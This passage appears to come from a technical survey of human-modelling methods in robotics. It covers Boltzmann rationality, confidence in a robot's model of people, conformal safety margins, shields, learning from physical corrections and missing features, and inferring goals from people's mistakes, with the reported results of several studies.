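In further simulations, Bajcsy measured how often the person's true future path stayed within the prediction, and how large the prediction was compared with the full forward reachable set. With δ = 0.02, the set-based prediction was about 45% as large as the full set and about twice as large as the Bayesian one. It remained accurate for simulated walkers ranging from perfectly efficient to completely random.

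Bajcsy then tested seven goals and seven obstacles that were missing from the robot's model. The more unexpected the behaviour was under the model, the more accuracy the Bayesian predictor lost, while the set-based method lost less. In one case, a person walking to the second goal went around an unknown obstacle, and the detour led the robot to infer the first goal. The Bayesian prediction shifted towards that wrong goal, but the set-based prediction still contained the person's real path.

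A prediction twice as large should contain the true path more often, whatever method produced it. Bajcsy did not compare predictions of equal size, so some of the advantage may come from their larger size rather than from how the method sorts actions.

### How long does the robot need to be sure?

A robot can guard against several kinds of behaviour at first and plan less cautiously once it has identified the right one. To find out how long identification takes, Bansal and colleagues assumed that one behaviour was the true one and ran the same reachability calculation, allowing only actions with a probability of at least δ under that behaviour. They then looked for the earliest and latest times at which the robot could become confident in it.

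In the paper's example, a predictable person walks almost straight ahead, while an unpredictable one moves in random directions. The robot starts 90% sure that the person is unpredictable. If the person is actually predictable, the robot needs 3.2 seconds to become 90% sure of it when they walk exactly straight, and 11.2 seconds when they stay 15 degrees off course, the least likely heading that the threshold allows. A cautious robot would therefore guard against both kinds of behaviour for the first 11.2 seconds.

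The longest time depends heavily on δ. Suppose the kitchen observer knows that the person wants the kettle and starts with a 90% belief in β = 0 and a 10% belief in β = 1. Each step left multiplies the odds of β = 1 by 2.6, so five steps left raise the belief in it to 93%. With δ = 0.15, "left" is the only allowed action, so five steps is the longest the observer could need. With δ = 0.05, the person may also step right, which a random walker (β = 0) does more often than someone with β = 1. There is then no longest time, because someone who kept stepping right would never convince the observer that β = 1.

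In *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online*, Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2021) applied this analysis to a simulated self-driving car turning left at a junction. An oncoming driver might go straight or turn. The car's plan guarded against both at first, then split into a separate plan for each. If the plan split too early, the car might have to commit to one before it had determined which way the driver was going.

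They compared a split after 0.33 seconds with one after the longest time the car could need to become 90% sure. A third planner guarded against both possibilities throughout. The table gives averages, and a negative gap means that the cars collided:

| Planner | Starting belief | Distance left to the car's goal | Smallest gap between cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guards against both throughout | Not used | 6.88 m | 0.73 m |
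| Splits after 0.33 seconds | Even | 6.10 m | −0.76 m |
| Splits after 0.33 seconds | Wrong | 5.13 m | −1.55 m |
| Splits after the longest time | Even | 3.42 m | 0.55 m |
| Splits after the longest time | Wrong | 5.25 m | 0.54 m |

Waiting for the longest time let the car make more progress than guarding against both throughout, and the average gap was only slightly smaller. But the gaps varied from run to run by more than their averages, so these figures do not show that every run was safe.

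Bajcsy and colleagues also calculated how quickly a robot that infers β could detect that its model was wrong. In their simulation, a person was in a bookshop and the robot predicted that they would walk to the door. The robot initially gave β = 0 and β = 1 equal probability. The minimum time it needed to raise the probability of β = 0 to 90% ranged from 0.9 to 2.72 seconds, depending on where the person started. Walking at the simulated speed of 0.6 metres per second, the person could cover 0.5 to 1.6 metres in that time.

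Detection was slowest in cramped corners, where any move that avoided the shelves could have been the start of a route to the door. It also took longer when the robot started with higher confidence in its model. Bajcsy and colleagues conclude that robots should be more careful around people in tight spaces.

### An emergency override

A robot can ignore unlikely human actions when it plans and still be ready for them if it has an emergency override, called a shield. Engineers first calculate a safe set, which is all the situations from which a fallback manoeuvre can prevent a collision whatever the person does. At each step, the shield checks whether any human action, however unlikely, could take the robot out of this set. If so, the fallback manoeuvre replaces the planned action. With δ = 0.05, the kitchen robot could plan a path close behind the person, but the shield would intervene before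 a step back could make a collision unavoidable.

Shield overrides tend to be abrupt, such as hard braking, and a planner that doesn't account for them may trigger them often. *SHARP* (Hu, Nakamura and Fisac, 2021) includes future overrides in the plan. The self-driving car infers β and the other driver's intended lane, then considers a limited number of possible futures, including some in which the shield would take over. It chooses the action with the lowest expected cost. In one overtaking test, the car stayed behind a driver who was about to change lanes, then overtook once there was room, without triggering the shield.

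Hu and colleagues tested the method on overtaking and at a junction, using 50 recorded human trajectories for each. They repeated the overtaking test with a simulated driver who reacted to the car. On average, the method's penalty score for the drive was at least 16% lower than that of a leading planner that did not anticipate overrides. Every planner had the same shield, so the improvement was in efficiency rather than safety.

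The shield still depends on assumptions about what people can physically do. If someone moves faster than the designers allowed for, or if the sensors measure their position wrongly, the fallback manoeuvre may start too late. The manoeuvre also needs enough space, which a small kitchen may not have.

### Setting the threshold from data

Bansal and colleagues leave the designer to choose δ. Conformal prediction instead uses records of past behaviour to decide how large a prediction must be. The designer chooses an acceptable failure rate α, ranks N recorded cases from best predicted to worst, and finds the case in position

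k = (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

The prediction must be large enough to include that case. It will then contain the next case with probability at least 1 − α, if the next case comes from the same source as the records. This guarantee holds even if the model is wrong about people, although a bad model will need larger predictions.

The record of 100 kitchen visits contains 87 steps left, 11 right and two back. The robot's model at even odds ranks "left" as the most likely move, then "right", then "back". For a failure rate of 5%, k is 96, and the 96th recorded step in that order is a step right, so the robot keeps "left" and "right" and drops "back". For a failure rate of 1%, k is 100, and the 100th is a step back, so the robot has to keep all three.

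The guarantee holds on average over everyone the robot meets. If one person in 100 goes back every morning to fetch their glasses, the robot can be wrong about that person every time and still meet a 5% error target.

For walking paths, the designer can measure how far each recorded person strayed from the predicted route and use the k-th smallest distance as a safety radius. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) applies conformal prediction to camera images and gives a separate set of possible positions for each body joint at each future moment. A robot working next to someone could then allow for a moving hand as well as where the person is standing.

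Records can mislead if people react to the robot. For example, a pedestrian who crosses in front of a slow car may wait if the car speeds up. The car chooses its speed partly from the safety radius, but changing its speed changes how pedestrians behave, and so the radius it needs. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, address this by changing the plan in stages:

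- The car starts with a radius known to be safe, such as two metres.
- It follows its plan several times and records how far pedestrians stray from the predicted path.
- It calculates a new radius from these records, adding a margin for how much pedestrians might react to the next plan.
- It adopts the new plan and repeats the process.

The margin is larger when the plan changes more. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues prove that each stage meets the chosen safety level with high probability. They demonstrate the method in two settings, one with a car and a pedestrian and the other with a quadcopter. The proof requires a safe starting radius and a limit on how strongly people respond to changes in the robot's behaviour. Both may be hard to establish for people the robot has never met.

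When a robot works with someone, it can also ask what they want. *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction* (Lidard, Pham and colleagues, 2024) applies a threshold to the person's possible intentions instead of their next movements. The robot keeps every intention whose predicted probability is high enough and works out the best response to each. If the responses are all the same, it goes ahead, and if they differ, it asks. For example, a robot fetching a mug doesn't need to ask whether the person wants tea or coffee, because it would fetch the mug either way.

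Lidard and colleagues used 400 recorded situations to choose the threshold and to adjust how sharply the model favours its leading guess. They allowed the correct response to be missing from the robot's options at most 15% of the time for navigation and 25% for sorting objects. The calibration procedure has at least a 99% chance of producing settings that stay within the limit.

The experiments compared the method with a robot that never asked for help and with KnowNo, an earlier conformal method that adjusts only the threshold. In the hallway task, a simulated robot car had to avoid a human-driven one. The two sorting tasks used real robot arms.

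| Task | Success without asking | KnowNo | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway | 59% | 87%, asked in 58% of trials | 86%, asked in 27% |
| Sorting with one arm | 58% | 75%, asked in 98% | 76%, asked in 87% |
| Sorting with two arms | 40% | 75%, asked in 93% | 75%, asked in 85% |

The new method succeeded about as often as KnowNo and asked fewer questions, although it still asked most of the time in the sorting tasks. Better predictions reduced the need to ask. When Lidard and colleagues gave the hallway robot a model that succeeded 68% of the time without help, the robot asked for help in only 4% of trials and succeeded in 87%.

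In a fourth task, a simulated robot had to stay near a person moving around a house. The robot that could ask the person questions succeeded 86% of the time, compared with 61% for the robot that never asked. Its rate of asking rounded to 0%, so the improvement must have come from something other than the person's answers.

The success rates in the table measure how often plans were correct. When the two-armed robot carried out 30 of its plans, only 67% succeeded, because the guarantee does not cover mistakes in movement. Lidard and colleagues also assume that the person's intention is on a fixed list and that the person can explain it when asked. Someone going back for their glasses could say so, but a robot that had planned only for the kettle and the coffee machine could do little with the answer.

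## What should a robot do with a correction that none of its goals explains?

People can correct a robot within reach by pushing it. Suppose a robot arm is carrying a tilting cup of coffee, and a person twists the arm to level the cup. If the robot's model covers only how far its hand is from the table, no goal in its hypothesis space explains the correction, but the robot still has to respond to it.

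### How a push teaches the wrong lesson

Robots that learn from pushes usually describe a path by its features, which are measurable aspects of the motion such as its speed or its distance from the table. Each feature has a weight, and the cost of a path is the weighted sum of its features:

cost = θ · Φ(path)

Here Φ is the list of feature values and θ is the list of weights. Cost is negative reward, so the robot looks for the path with the lowest cost. Each setting of the weights is an objective, just as the kettle and the coffee machine were goals in the kitchen example.

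When someone pushes the arm, the robot guesses the path they would have preferred by bending its planned path in the direction of the push. It then changes the weights:

new θ = old θ − α × (Φ of the bent path − Φ of the planned path)

The number α sets how fast the robot learns. If the person pushes the arm down, the total distance from the table falls, so the weight on that distance rises and the robot stays lower for the rest of the trip.

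A twist that levels the cup will usually also move the hand a little. Suppose the twist reduces the total distance from the table by 0.4, and α is 1. The weight on table distance then rises by 0.4, although the person has no opinion about height. The cup stays tilted because the objective doesn't include its angle, and the person may now have to push the arm back up.

*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of the same error, in which a person pushes a robot's arm away from their body. If the robot has no feature for distance from people, it detects only that its hand has moved nearer the table, and learns to move lower. Keeping a probability for each objective it considers does not prevent this, because Bayes' rule only compares those objectives with one another.

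### Low β for every objective

In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) take the idea of model confidence from Fisac and colleagues' work with a quadcopter and apply it to what the robot itself should try to achieve.

The robot keeps a joint belief over objectives and β, as the kitchen observer did over goals and β. If the person demonstrates a whole path, the robot computes the path's likelihood with the Boltzmann model, using −θ·Φ(path) in place of the Q-value.

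A robot can infer only the product of β and the reward scale from behaviour, so a low β would mean nothing if the weights could be any size. Bobu and colleagues therefore give every weight vector a length of 1, so that the squares of its weights add up to 1. This makes the values of β comparable across objectives.

The robot flags an input as unexplained if, for every objective, the most probable β is below a threshold ε. The kitchen observer that started with equal belief in β = 0, 1 and 3 can run the same test with ε = 0.5. After a step back, β = 0 has a probability of 95% if the goal is the kettle and 89% if it is the coffee machine, so the observer raises a flag. After a step left, the most probable β is still 0 for the coffee machine but 3 for the kettle. The observer does not flag this step because it needs only one goal to explain it.

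### Twelve people and a cup of coffee

To test this on real demonstrations, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a seven-joint robot arm by hand as it carried a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf, past a laptop, to just above a table. The robot's model included three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. It had 19 possible objectives, which weighted these features in different proportions, and nine possible values of β from 0.01 to 100. The denominator of the Boltzmann formula should cover every possible path, but that was impractical, so the robot used a sample of 1,500.

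| What people tried to do | Did the robot have the feature? | What the robot inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | High β in 10 of 12 demonstrations, usually with the right objective |
| Keep the cup away from their body | No | Low β for every objective |
| Keep the cup away from their body, from another starting position | No | Low β for some demonstrations, but high β for "avoid the laptop" for others |
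| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | Unclear from one demonstration, right from all 12 together |

The first two cases went as intended. The table case shows that a low β can be a false alarm. The robot summed the hand's distance from the table over the whole path, so the ideal demonstration lowered the hand at once and then kept it just above the surface. Most people lowered it gradually, which counted as careless under the robot's formula. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't tell a missing objective from a wrong model of how people behave.

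In the third, more worrying case, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also happened to avoid the laptop, so the robot became confident that its objective was to avoid the laptop, which nobody had intended. The other demonstrations from the same starting position passed close to the laptop. Pooling all 12 lowered the robot's confidence, but avoiding the laptop remained somewhat more likely than the alternatives.

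A wrong goal can happen to explain a person's action well. Bobu and colleagues consider this perhaps the biggest limitation of their approach, and a richer hypothesis space makes it worse. Suppose the kitchen observer also considered the fridge as a possible goal, and the fridge stood behind the person. A step back to fetch the glasses would then fit the fridge well, so β would stay high and the observer would not flag the step as unexplained. Adding goals leaves fewer actions unexplained, but some of the new explanations will be wrong. The only remedy is more input of more varied kinds, since a wrong objective is unlikely to explain all of it. Such input is hard to get when the robot has felt only one push.

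The four cases illustrate how β behaves, but Bobu and colleagues judged them by inspecting the robot's beliefs. They did not measure how often a flag would have been right.

### How much harder did the person push than they needed to?

A robot can take its time analysing a demonstration, but it has to respond to a push while the arm is still moving. Updating every pairing of θ and β takes too long, so Bobu and colleagues estimate β first and then the objective. They introduced this part of the method in their 2018 paper, where they call an explainable push "relevant".

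They assume that the person decides how the features should change and then pushes about as gently as that change allows. The estimate is

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here u is the push, measured as a twisting force on each joint, and ‖u‖² is the effort it took. u* is the gentlest push that would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount, k is the number of joints, and λ sets how strongly people are assumed to avoid effort. The bracket is therefore the effort the person used beyond what the change in those features required.

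The formula comes from finding the β that makes the push most likely. With an approximation for the sum over all possible pushes, the likelihood is proportional to

β^(k/2) × exp(−βλ × unexplained effort)

The first factor grows with β, because a precise person's pushes would cluster tightly around the gentlest one. The second shrinks as β grows, because a precise person would waste little effort. Taking the logarithm of their product and setting its slope to zero gives k/(2β) = λ × unexplained effort, which rearranges to the formula for β̂.

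For example, if k = 7 and λ = 1, and someone who wants the arm lower pushes almost straight down with an effort of 10 where 9 would have been enough, β̂ is 3.5. Someone who wants the cup level twists the arm, also with an effort of 10. The twist lowers the hand slightly, but a downward push with an effort of 1 would have lowered it just as far, so β̂ is 0.39.

A robot can't interpret 0.39 without knowing what values to expect, since the size of β̂ depends on λ. Bobu and colleagues therefore collected examples from twelve more people, who each pushed the arm while it carried a cup, trying to change its distance from the table, its distance from themselves or the angle of the cup. The experimenters knew what each person was trying to correct, so they could calculate β̂ both for a robot that had that feature and for one that did not. β̂ was significantly higher when the robot had the feature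 (p = 0.0017) and close to zero when it did not. The unexplained pushes still changed the robot's known features noticeably, so a robot that learned from every push would have changed its weights for no good reason.

The robot uses these examples to turn β̂ into a probability that the push was explainable. People often change several features by accident, so it makes a separate estimate for each feature it knows. The learning rule becomes

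new θ = old θ − α × p × (Φ of the bent path − Φ of the planned path)

where p is the probability that the push was explainable, given both β̂ and the change in the features. If p is 1, this is the standard rule, and if p is 0, the weights stay as they were. If p is 0.1 for the twist that levelled the cup, the weight on table distance rises by 0.04 instead of 0.4.

### Did people notice the difference?

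In a user study with another 12 people, the arm took a cup from the participant and put it on the table. In two of the four tasks it carried the cup too high, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each fault, the robot had the relevant feature in one task but not in the other. Participants saw the faulty path and the desired one, then corrected the arm by hand. Each did every task with both learning rules, without knowing how either worked.

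Bobu and colleagues measured regret, defined here as the difference in features between the ideal path and the robot's path. They also measured how far the weights moved in total during learning, because a large total suggests that the weights kept changing direction.

| Measure | Robot had the feature | Robot lacked the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | No significant difference (p = 0.9991) | Lower with estimated β (p = 0.001) |
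| Distance the weights travelled | No significant difference (p = 0.16) | Shorter with estimated β (p = 0.0025) |

In a survey, participants reported less unintended learning with the new rule (p = 0.0046). Their answers about whether the robot completed the task or understood what they wanted did not differ significantly. That makes sense, because a robot that doesn't learn from a twist still doesn't level the cup, though it avoids spoiling the rest of the movement.

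The method needs labelled examples of pushes and some hand-tuning. One setting controls how the robot models the features after an unexplained push, and if it is much too low or high, the robot goes back to learning from every push. Bobu and colleagues had no automatic way to choose this setting. Most participants had technical backgrounds, and all of them had seen the path they were supposed to teach.

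### Ignoring, asking and hedging

Shrinking the update is close to ignoring the push, an approach Bobu and colleagues suggest for a robot that is doing its own task and gets an occasional nudge. The robot keeps what it has already learned, but it may also dismiss a clumsy push about a feature it knows, and the person can't tell why nothing changed. Ignoring an order to stop is also much more serious than ignoring a nudge to a cup.

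One suggestion is that a robot working with a person, such as on carrying a heavy object, should stop and ask for clarification. This takes time, and repeated false alarms would be irritating. The robot may also be unable to use the answer, as with the glasses in the hall.

A third option, which needs no threshold, is to hedge by choosing the plan with the lowest expected cost across all the objectives. This has the same effect as ignoring the push if β is almost certainly 0 for every objective, but lets the robot learn a little if the objectives partly explain the push.

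Bobu and colleagues also mention a version that multiplies each objective's cost by β, so that the robot prioritises the objectives it is surest of. After a step back in the kitchen, this would bring back the original problem, because it makes the robot favour the best available explanation even when all the explanations are poor. The cases with β = 0 would have no weight, and the rest would give the coffee machine 73% of the weight, as if the observer had fixed β at 1 from the start.

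### Teaching the robot the missing feature

None of these responses levels the cup, because the robot still has no way to represent the cup's angle. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), when β̂ falls below a threshold, the robot asks the person to teach it the missing feature before it changes any weights.

Bobu and colleagues ask the person to teach the feature through "feature traces", moving the arm from a position where the feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach a robot to avoid a laptop, the person starts with the robot's hand above the laptop and draws it away, then repeats this in other directions and from other heights. For the tilted cup, a trace could start with the cup on its side and end with it upright. Demonstrating the whole task again would be harder to learn from, because many reward functions could explain a handful of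 demonstrations, and the robot would have to work out what matters and how much at the same time.

A neural network then learns a feature value φ, between 0 and 1, for every position of the arm. It assumes that the value falls along each trace, with some allowance for mistakes:

P(s ranks above s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))

This is the Boltzmann model applied to pairs of positions. Every pair along a trace is a training example, so a trace of 39 positions, the average in the experiments, gives 741 examples. The network also learns to give similar values to the starting positions of all traces, and similar values to their end positions. The robot adds the new feature with an initial weight of 0, then uses the push it could not explain to set that weight.

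Bobu and colleagues compared learning the missing feature first, from traces, with training a neural network to learn the reward from demonstrations by maximum entropy IRL. In three tasks on a real arm, the robot knew two features and lacked a third. Learning the missing feature first gave a more accurate reward function whatever the amount of data (p < 0.0001), although the demonstrations contained more data points than the traces.

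Twelve people with technical backgrounds then taught three features in a simulator, using ten traces for each. Their features were far better than untrained ones and not significantly worse than an expert's (p = 0.096). Combined with an expert's corrections, these features also gave more accurate rewards than the demonstration method, even though that method had expert demonstrations from the real arm.

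The experimenters had told these participants which feature to teach. Someone who has just grabbed a robot arm may know only that something looked wrong, and Bobu and colleagues had not yet tested whether such a person could produce useful traces. They also expect difficulty with abstract features such as comfort. In a longer version of the work, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022), people taught every feature from scratch. The method still usually beat the demonstration method, but the results were less clear when novices taught the features in simulation.

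A robot may not always need a separate lesson for each feature. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) compares its own learner with the feature-trace method and a standard corrections learner. Its learner did better than both when one or more features were missing. The demonstrations and corrections came from a simulated person who knew the correct reward, so the result is weak evidence of how the methods would perform with human teachers.

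### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

A feature trace can be as ambiguous as a push. Moving the arm away from a laptop may also move it away from the edge of the table, or from a cup beside the laptop. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) proposes that the person change the scene instead. The robot replays the same motion while the person moves objects in virtual or augmented reality, until the motion becomes acceptable. Because the arm's motion stays the same, only the object that moved can explain the edit.

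They tested this with a laptop that the robot should avoid and a cup beside it that didn't matter. When the learners had only traces made by moving the arm, all of them learned to avoid the whole area around the cup and the laptop. With traces made by moving the laptop, one version of the new method learned something close to the correct feature. That version used measurements its designers had chosen, such as the distance from the hand to each object. Two other versions, which had to work out the relevant relations, learned to avoid too wide an area. The original feature-trace method could not link the feature to the laptop.

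This partly answers the worry that a wrong objective will explain a push, because the person can supply evidence that separates the candidate objectives. But Ngui and colleagues generated all the traces themselves and have not yet studied whether ordinary users would know when to move the arm and when to move the laptop.

### Asking about the right thing

A robot may have the right feature and still not know how much it matters. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) imagine someone demonstrating how to carry a cup of coffee. The person keeps the cup upright every time but passes a laptop at various distances. They may not care about the laptop, or they may have been concentrating on the cup.

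Merker and colleagues give each feature its own β, which represents how much attention the person paid to it:

P(path | θ,β) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(path))

If βᵢ is 0, the weight θᵢ has no effect on the behaviour, so the robot can't learn θᵢ from the demonstrations. A single β for the whole demonstration would hide this, because the person was careful about some things and careless about others.

The robot looks for neglected features by measuring how much each one varies between demonstrations. It compares this variation with that of simulated demonstrators who either pursued the feature or ignored it. A language model first removes features that few people would care about, such as the distance to an apple. The robot then names the feature it is unsure of and asks for demonstrations that deal with it. It learns from both sets of demonstrations, giving most weight to the named feature in the new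 ones and to the other features in the old ones.

In simulation, this generally recovered the reward faster than asking about randomly chosen features. Merker and colleagues then tested the requests on 12 people with a real robot arm. The robot asked for demonstrations either without comment, after showing its current behaviour, or after naming the feature. On average, naming the feature improved the learned reward by 2.1% of the possible range, while the other two requests made it 1.8% and 1.6% worse (p < 0.001).

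Much of this gain came from the weighting. Without it, the demonstrations that followed an explanation also made the reward worse, by 1.7%. When all three conditions used the weighting, they no longer differed significantly. The explanation did change what people concentrated on. After only watching the robot, they often picked the wrong feature to correct. But the explanation didn't significantly reduce their workload, and five people preferred it while five preferred watching the robot.

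Asking for another demonstration also returns the problem to someone who has already struggled with it. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, a second paper from 2026, Merker, Walker and Bobu have the robot show two paths and ask which is better. The robot starts with what the demonstrations revealed about the features people attended to, treats all weights on the neglected features as equally plausible, and assumes the weights on irrelevant features are near zero. It then picks the pair of paths whose answer should reduce its uncertainty the most. The two paths tend to differ in the neglected features.

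In simulation, this starting belief gave 13.0% more reward than the standard method after five questions and 11.3% more after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in a task with two neglected features. Telling the simulated person to consider only the neglected feature helped at first, but when there was only one such feature, performance later declined because the answers no longer contained information about how to balance it against the others.

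Twelve people answered ten questions about each of two tasks under four conditions. The better starting belief and the explanation each improved the learned reward (both p < 0.001), and together they improved it by more than the sum of their separate gains (p = 0.002). Explanations made the questions easier to answer and reduced the workload (both p = 0.002), though people did not significantly prefer them. One participant was unsure how much to favour the named feature over the rest. The participants reported much less physical effort than the people who gave demonstrations in the earlier study (3.8 against 31.7 on a standard workload scale), but their overall workload was not significantly lower (17.4 against 24.2).

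In both user studies, the experimenters told the robot which feature was neglected, so the results do not show how well people would respond to a robot that had made the wrong diagnosis. Both methods also choose their questions from a list of features that the robot already has. If the angle of the cup is not on that list, the robot will never ask about it, however many demonstrations it sees.

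## How can an observer tell a mistake from a change of goal?

Suppose someone who has made tea every morning for months walks into the kitchen and steps right, towards the coffee machine. They may be half asleep and have turned the wrong way. They may have planned badly, going to fetch a mug from beside the coffee machine before switching the kettle on, when they could have fetched it while the water boiled. They may think the kettle is still on the right, where it stood last week. Or they may want coffee today.

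An observer can compare these explanations with Bayes' rule, as it compares goals, by giving each one a prior and its own model of what the person would do. Someone who believes that the mug or the kettle is beside the coffee machine is as likely to step right as someone who wants coffee. With some invented priors and the kitchen's probabilities at β = 1, the comparison looks like this:

| Explanation | Prior | Probability of a step right | After the step | Helpful response |
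|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heading for the kettle, and slipped | 90% | 0.117 | 56% | Do nothing |
| Fetching a mug too early | 3% | 0.844 | 13% | Switch the kettle on |
| Wrong about where the kettle is | 2% | 0.844 | 9% | Point to the kettle |
| Wants coffee today | 5% | 0.844 | 22% | Get the coffee ready |

A second step right would cut the probability of a slip to 15% and raise that of a new goal to 43%. But more steps right can't distinguish between bad planning, a false belief and a new goal, because the person would take the same steps in all three cases. The observer has to wait until the person reaches the coffee machine. Picking up a mug there would suggest bad planning, looking around for the kettle would suggest a false belief, and starting to make coffee would suggest a new goal.

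The length of a detour can also help. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* gives the example of someone who leaves the house and turns back for their keys. They may have taken a step too many if they turn back after one step, but they probably failed to plan if they have walked all the way to the bus stop.

### People who plan a little at a time

The Boltzmann model puts all the randomness into the choice of action, as if the person knew every Q-value but sometimes chose badly. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) puts the randomness into the planning instead. The simulated person plans a few steps ahead, carries out that partial plan, and then plans again.

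The model person plans by exploring possible future states. Each state has an estimated total cost f, which is the cost of reaching it plus a rough guess at the cost from there to the goal. The standard search algorithm A* always explores the state with the lowest f next. The model person instead picks a state with probability proportional to exp(−f/γ), where a higher γ means a more haphazard search. They stop when they find the goal or have explored as many states as their budget allows, which is a random number, usually neither very small nor very large. They then head for the last state they considered, and plan again when they get there or when something unexpected happens.

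An agent that looks only a few steps ahead is quite likely to fail in some situations. In one test world, an agent wants one of three gems, and each key opens one door and is then used up. A short-sighted agent may use a key on the first door it meets and no longer be able to reach its gem. In one such case in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, human observers recognised that the agent wanted the red gem as soon as it unlocked the door. A Boltzmann observer instead shifted towards inferring that the agent wanted the yellow gem, because the agent could still reach that one without a key.

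Zhi-Xuan and colleagues infer the goal with an algorithm called sequential inverse plan search. The observer keeps a set of hypotheses, each with a goal and a partial plan. When the agent moves, the observer gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted the move. It extends a plan only when the plan runs out or the agent reaches a state the plan did not cover. It can also drop unlikely hypotheses and later bring back a goal it dropped too soon. A standard Bayesian IRL observer has to work out good behaviour for every goal before it starts, which takes far longer in a large world.

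The table gives the share of cases in which each method ranked the true goal first after seeing three quarters of the actions, and the average computing time per step:

| World | Possible goals | Sequential inverse plan search | Bayesian IRL | Bayesian IRL with advance knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 67%, 2.6 s | 92%, 0.2 s | 86%, 0.1 s |
| Keys and gems | 3 | 74%, 0.9 s | 33%, 154 s | 80%, 7 s |
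| Spelling with blocks | 5 | 91%, 4.2 s | 56%, 64 s | 96%, 2.1 s |
| Computer intrusion | 20 | 87%, 28 s | 5%, 1,069 s | 100%, 6 s |

The method in the last column relied on advance knowledge of which states the agent would visit, so nobody could use it in practice. Ordinary Bayesian IRL did better in the taxi world, which has only 125 states, but it did no better than guessing in the gem and intrusion worlds.

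The comparison favours the new method, because the inefficient agents planned exactly as the observer assumed. When Zhi-Xuan and colleagues gave the agents different settings or a different way of choosing actions, accuracy in the gem world ranged from 53% to 90%. On routes taken by five people, accuracy was 79% in the gem world and 73% in the spelling world. The model therefore seems to approximate human planning reasonably well in small puzzles.

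Eight people also inferred the goals in ten gem-world cases, six of which involved inefficient or failed plans. The algorithm's probabilities correlated with their average judgements at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for Bayesian IRL with advance knowledge.

### Slips, bad plans and misspelt goals

*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* adds random slips to this planner and lets the agent pursue a garbled version of its goal. For example, an agent stacking lettered blocks to spell "pear" might build "paer" first. Human observers named "pear" as soon as all four letters were in the stack. A Boltzmann observer rated "reap" as more likely, because the agent could reach it from "paer" in fewer moves.

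The full model's inferences correlated with people's at 0.87 in the gem world (18 people) and 0.86 in the spelling world (27 people). Versions that left out one kind of error did worse overall. In the gem world, models that allowed only for slips were slightly better when the agent had slipped, but much worse when it had planned badly. But in the spelling world, the Boltzmann model did well even when the agent planned badly, possibly because those mistakes took only one or two moves to undo.

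The participants were better at inferring goals than at explaining what had gone wrong. They noticed 81% of the mistakes in the gem world and 70% in the spelling world, but classified slips correctly only 20% of the time. An observer may therefore be able to infer the right goal without correctly explaining the mistake, but it needs the right explanation to choose the right kind of help. The model assumes that the agent's underlying goal never changes, so it would have to treat a real change of mind as an error.

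### How much does this person think ahead?

The Boltzmann model gives a wrong turn the same probability in an easy maze as in a hard one when the two turns lose the same amount of value. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) describes an agent that prefers an orange star to a blue one but settles for the blue star when the route to the orange one is hard to find. An observer who ignored the difficulty of the search might conclude that the agent's preferences had changed.

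Their model infers a budget n, which is how many steps of planning the agent completes before it acts:

P(a | s,goal) = Σ P(n) × P(a | s,goal,n)

Trying every budget separately would be slow, so Jacob and colleagues use planning methods that an agent can interrupt at any point and still get an answer. Running such a method once with the largest budget also produces the answers for all the smaller budgets.

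In a simulated maze with five exits, the model predicted 44% of the agents' next moves, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model. It also recovered the agents' budgets almost perfectly. Conditions were ideal, because the agents planned exactly as the model assumed.

With real people the gains were small. The model predicted 44.2% of moves in human chess games, compared with 43.8% for a model that adjusted how the search explored instead of how long it ran. In a game where one player describes a colour for another to pick out, it did about as well as the Boltzmann version. The inferred budgets were more useful than the predictions. In chess they rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed per move, as they should if they measure how much a player thinks. An assistant could use such an estimate to decide when to offer a hint.

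### When the person is wrong about the world

Someone with a false belief may plan carefully and still go the wrong way. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) models people who misunderstand what their actions will do. They choose well according to their own transition function (their beliefs about how actions change the world), which may differ from the real one. For instance, people tend to underestimate inertia, so they may steer a moving object as though it would stop when they let go.

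The observer first watches the person attempt tasks whose rewards it already knows. It looks for the transition function that makes the person's actions most probable, and requires the Q-values to be consistent with that function. It then uses this function to infer what the person wants in new tasks.

The known tasks need to vary. If the person only ever tries to reach one target, the observer can explain anything they do by supposing they believe every action leads straight there. Several targets rule this out, because the same beliefs must explain the person's behaviour in all of them. In the kitchen, an experimenter could ask someone to fetch the kettle and then to make coffee. If they step to the right both times, they are probably wrong about where the kettle is.

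Reddy and colleagues tested this on a simulated person in a grid who had the controls mixed up, so that pressing "left" might move them down. Standard maximum entropy IRL failed to learn the person's reward function, but succeeded when given the beliefs the new method had inferred. A method that tried to learn the beliefs and rewards together did much worse, which is relevant to the wider doubt about whether an observer can identify biases at all.

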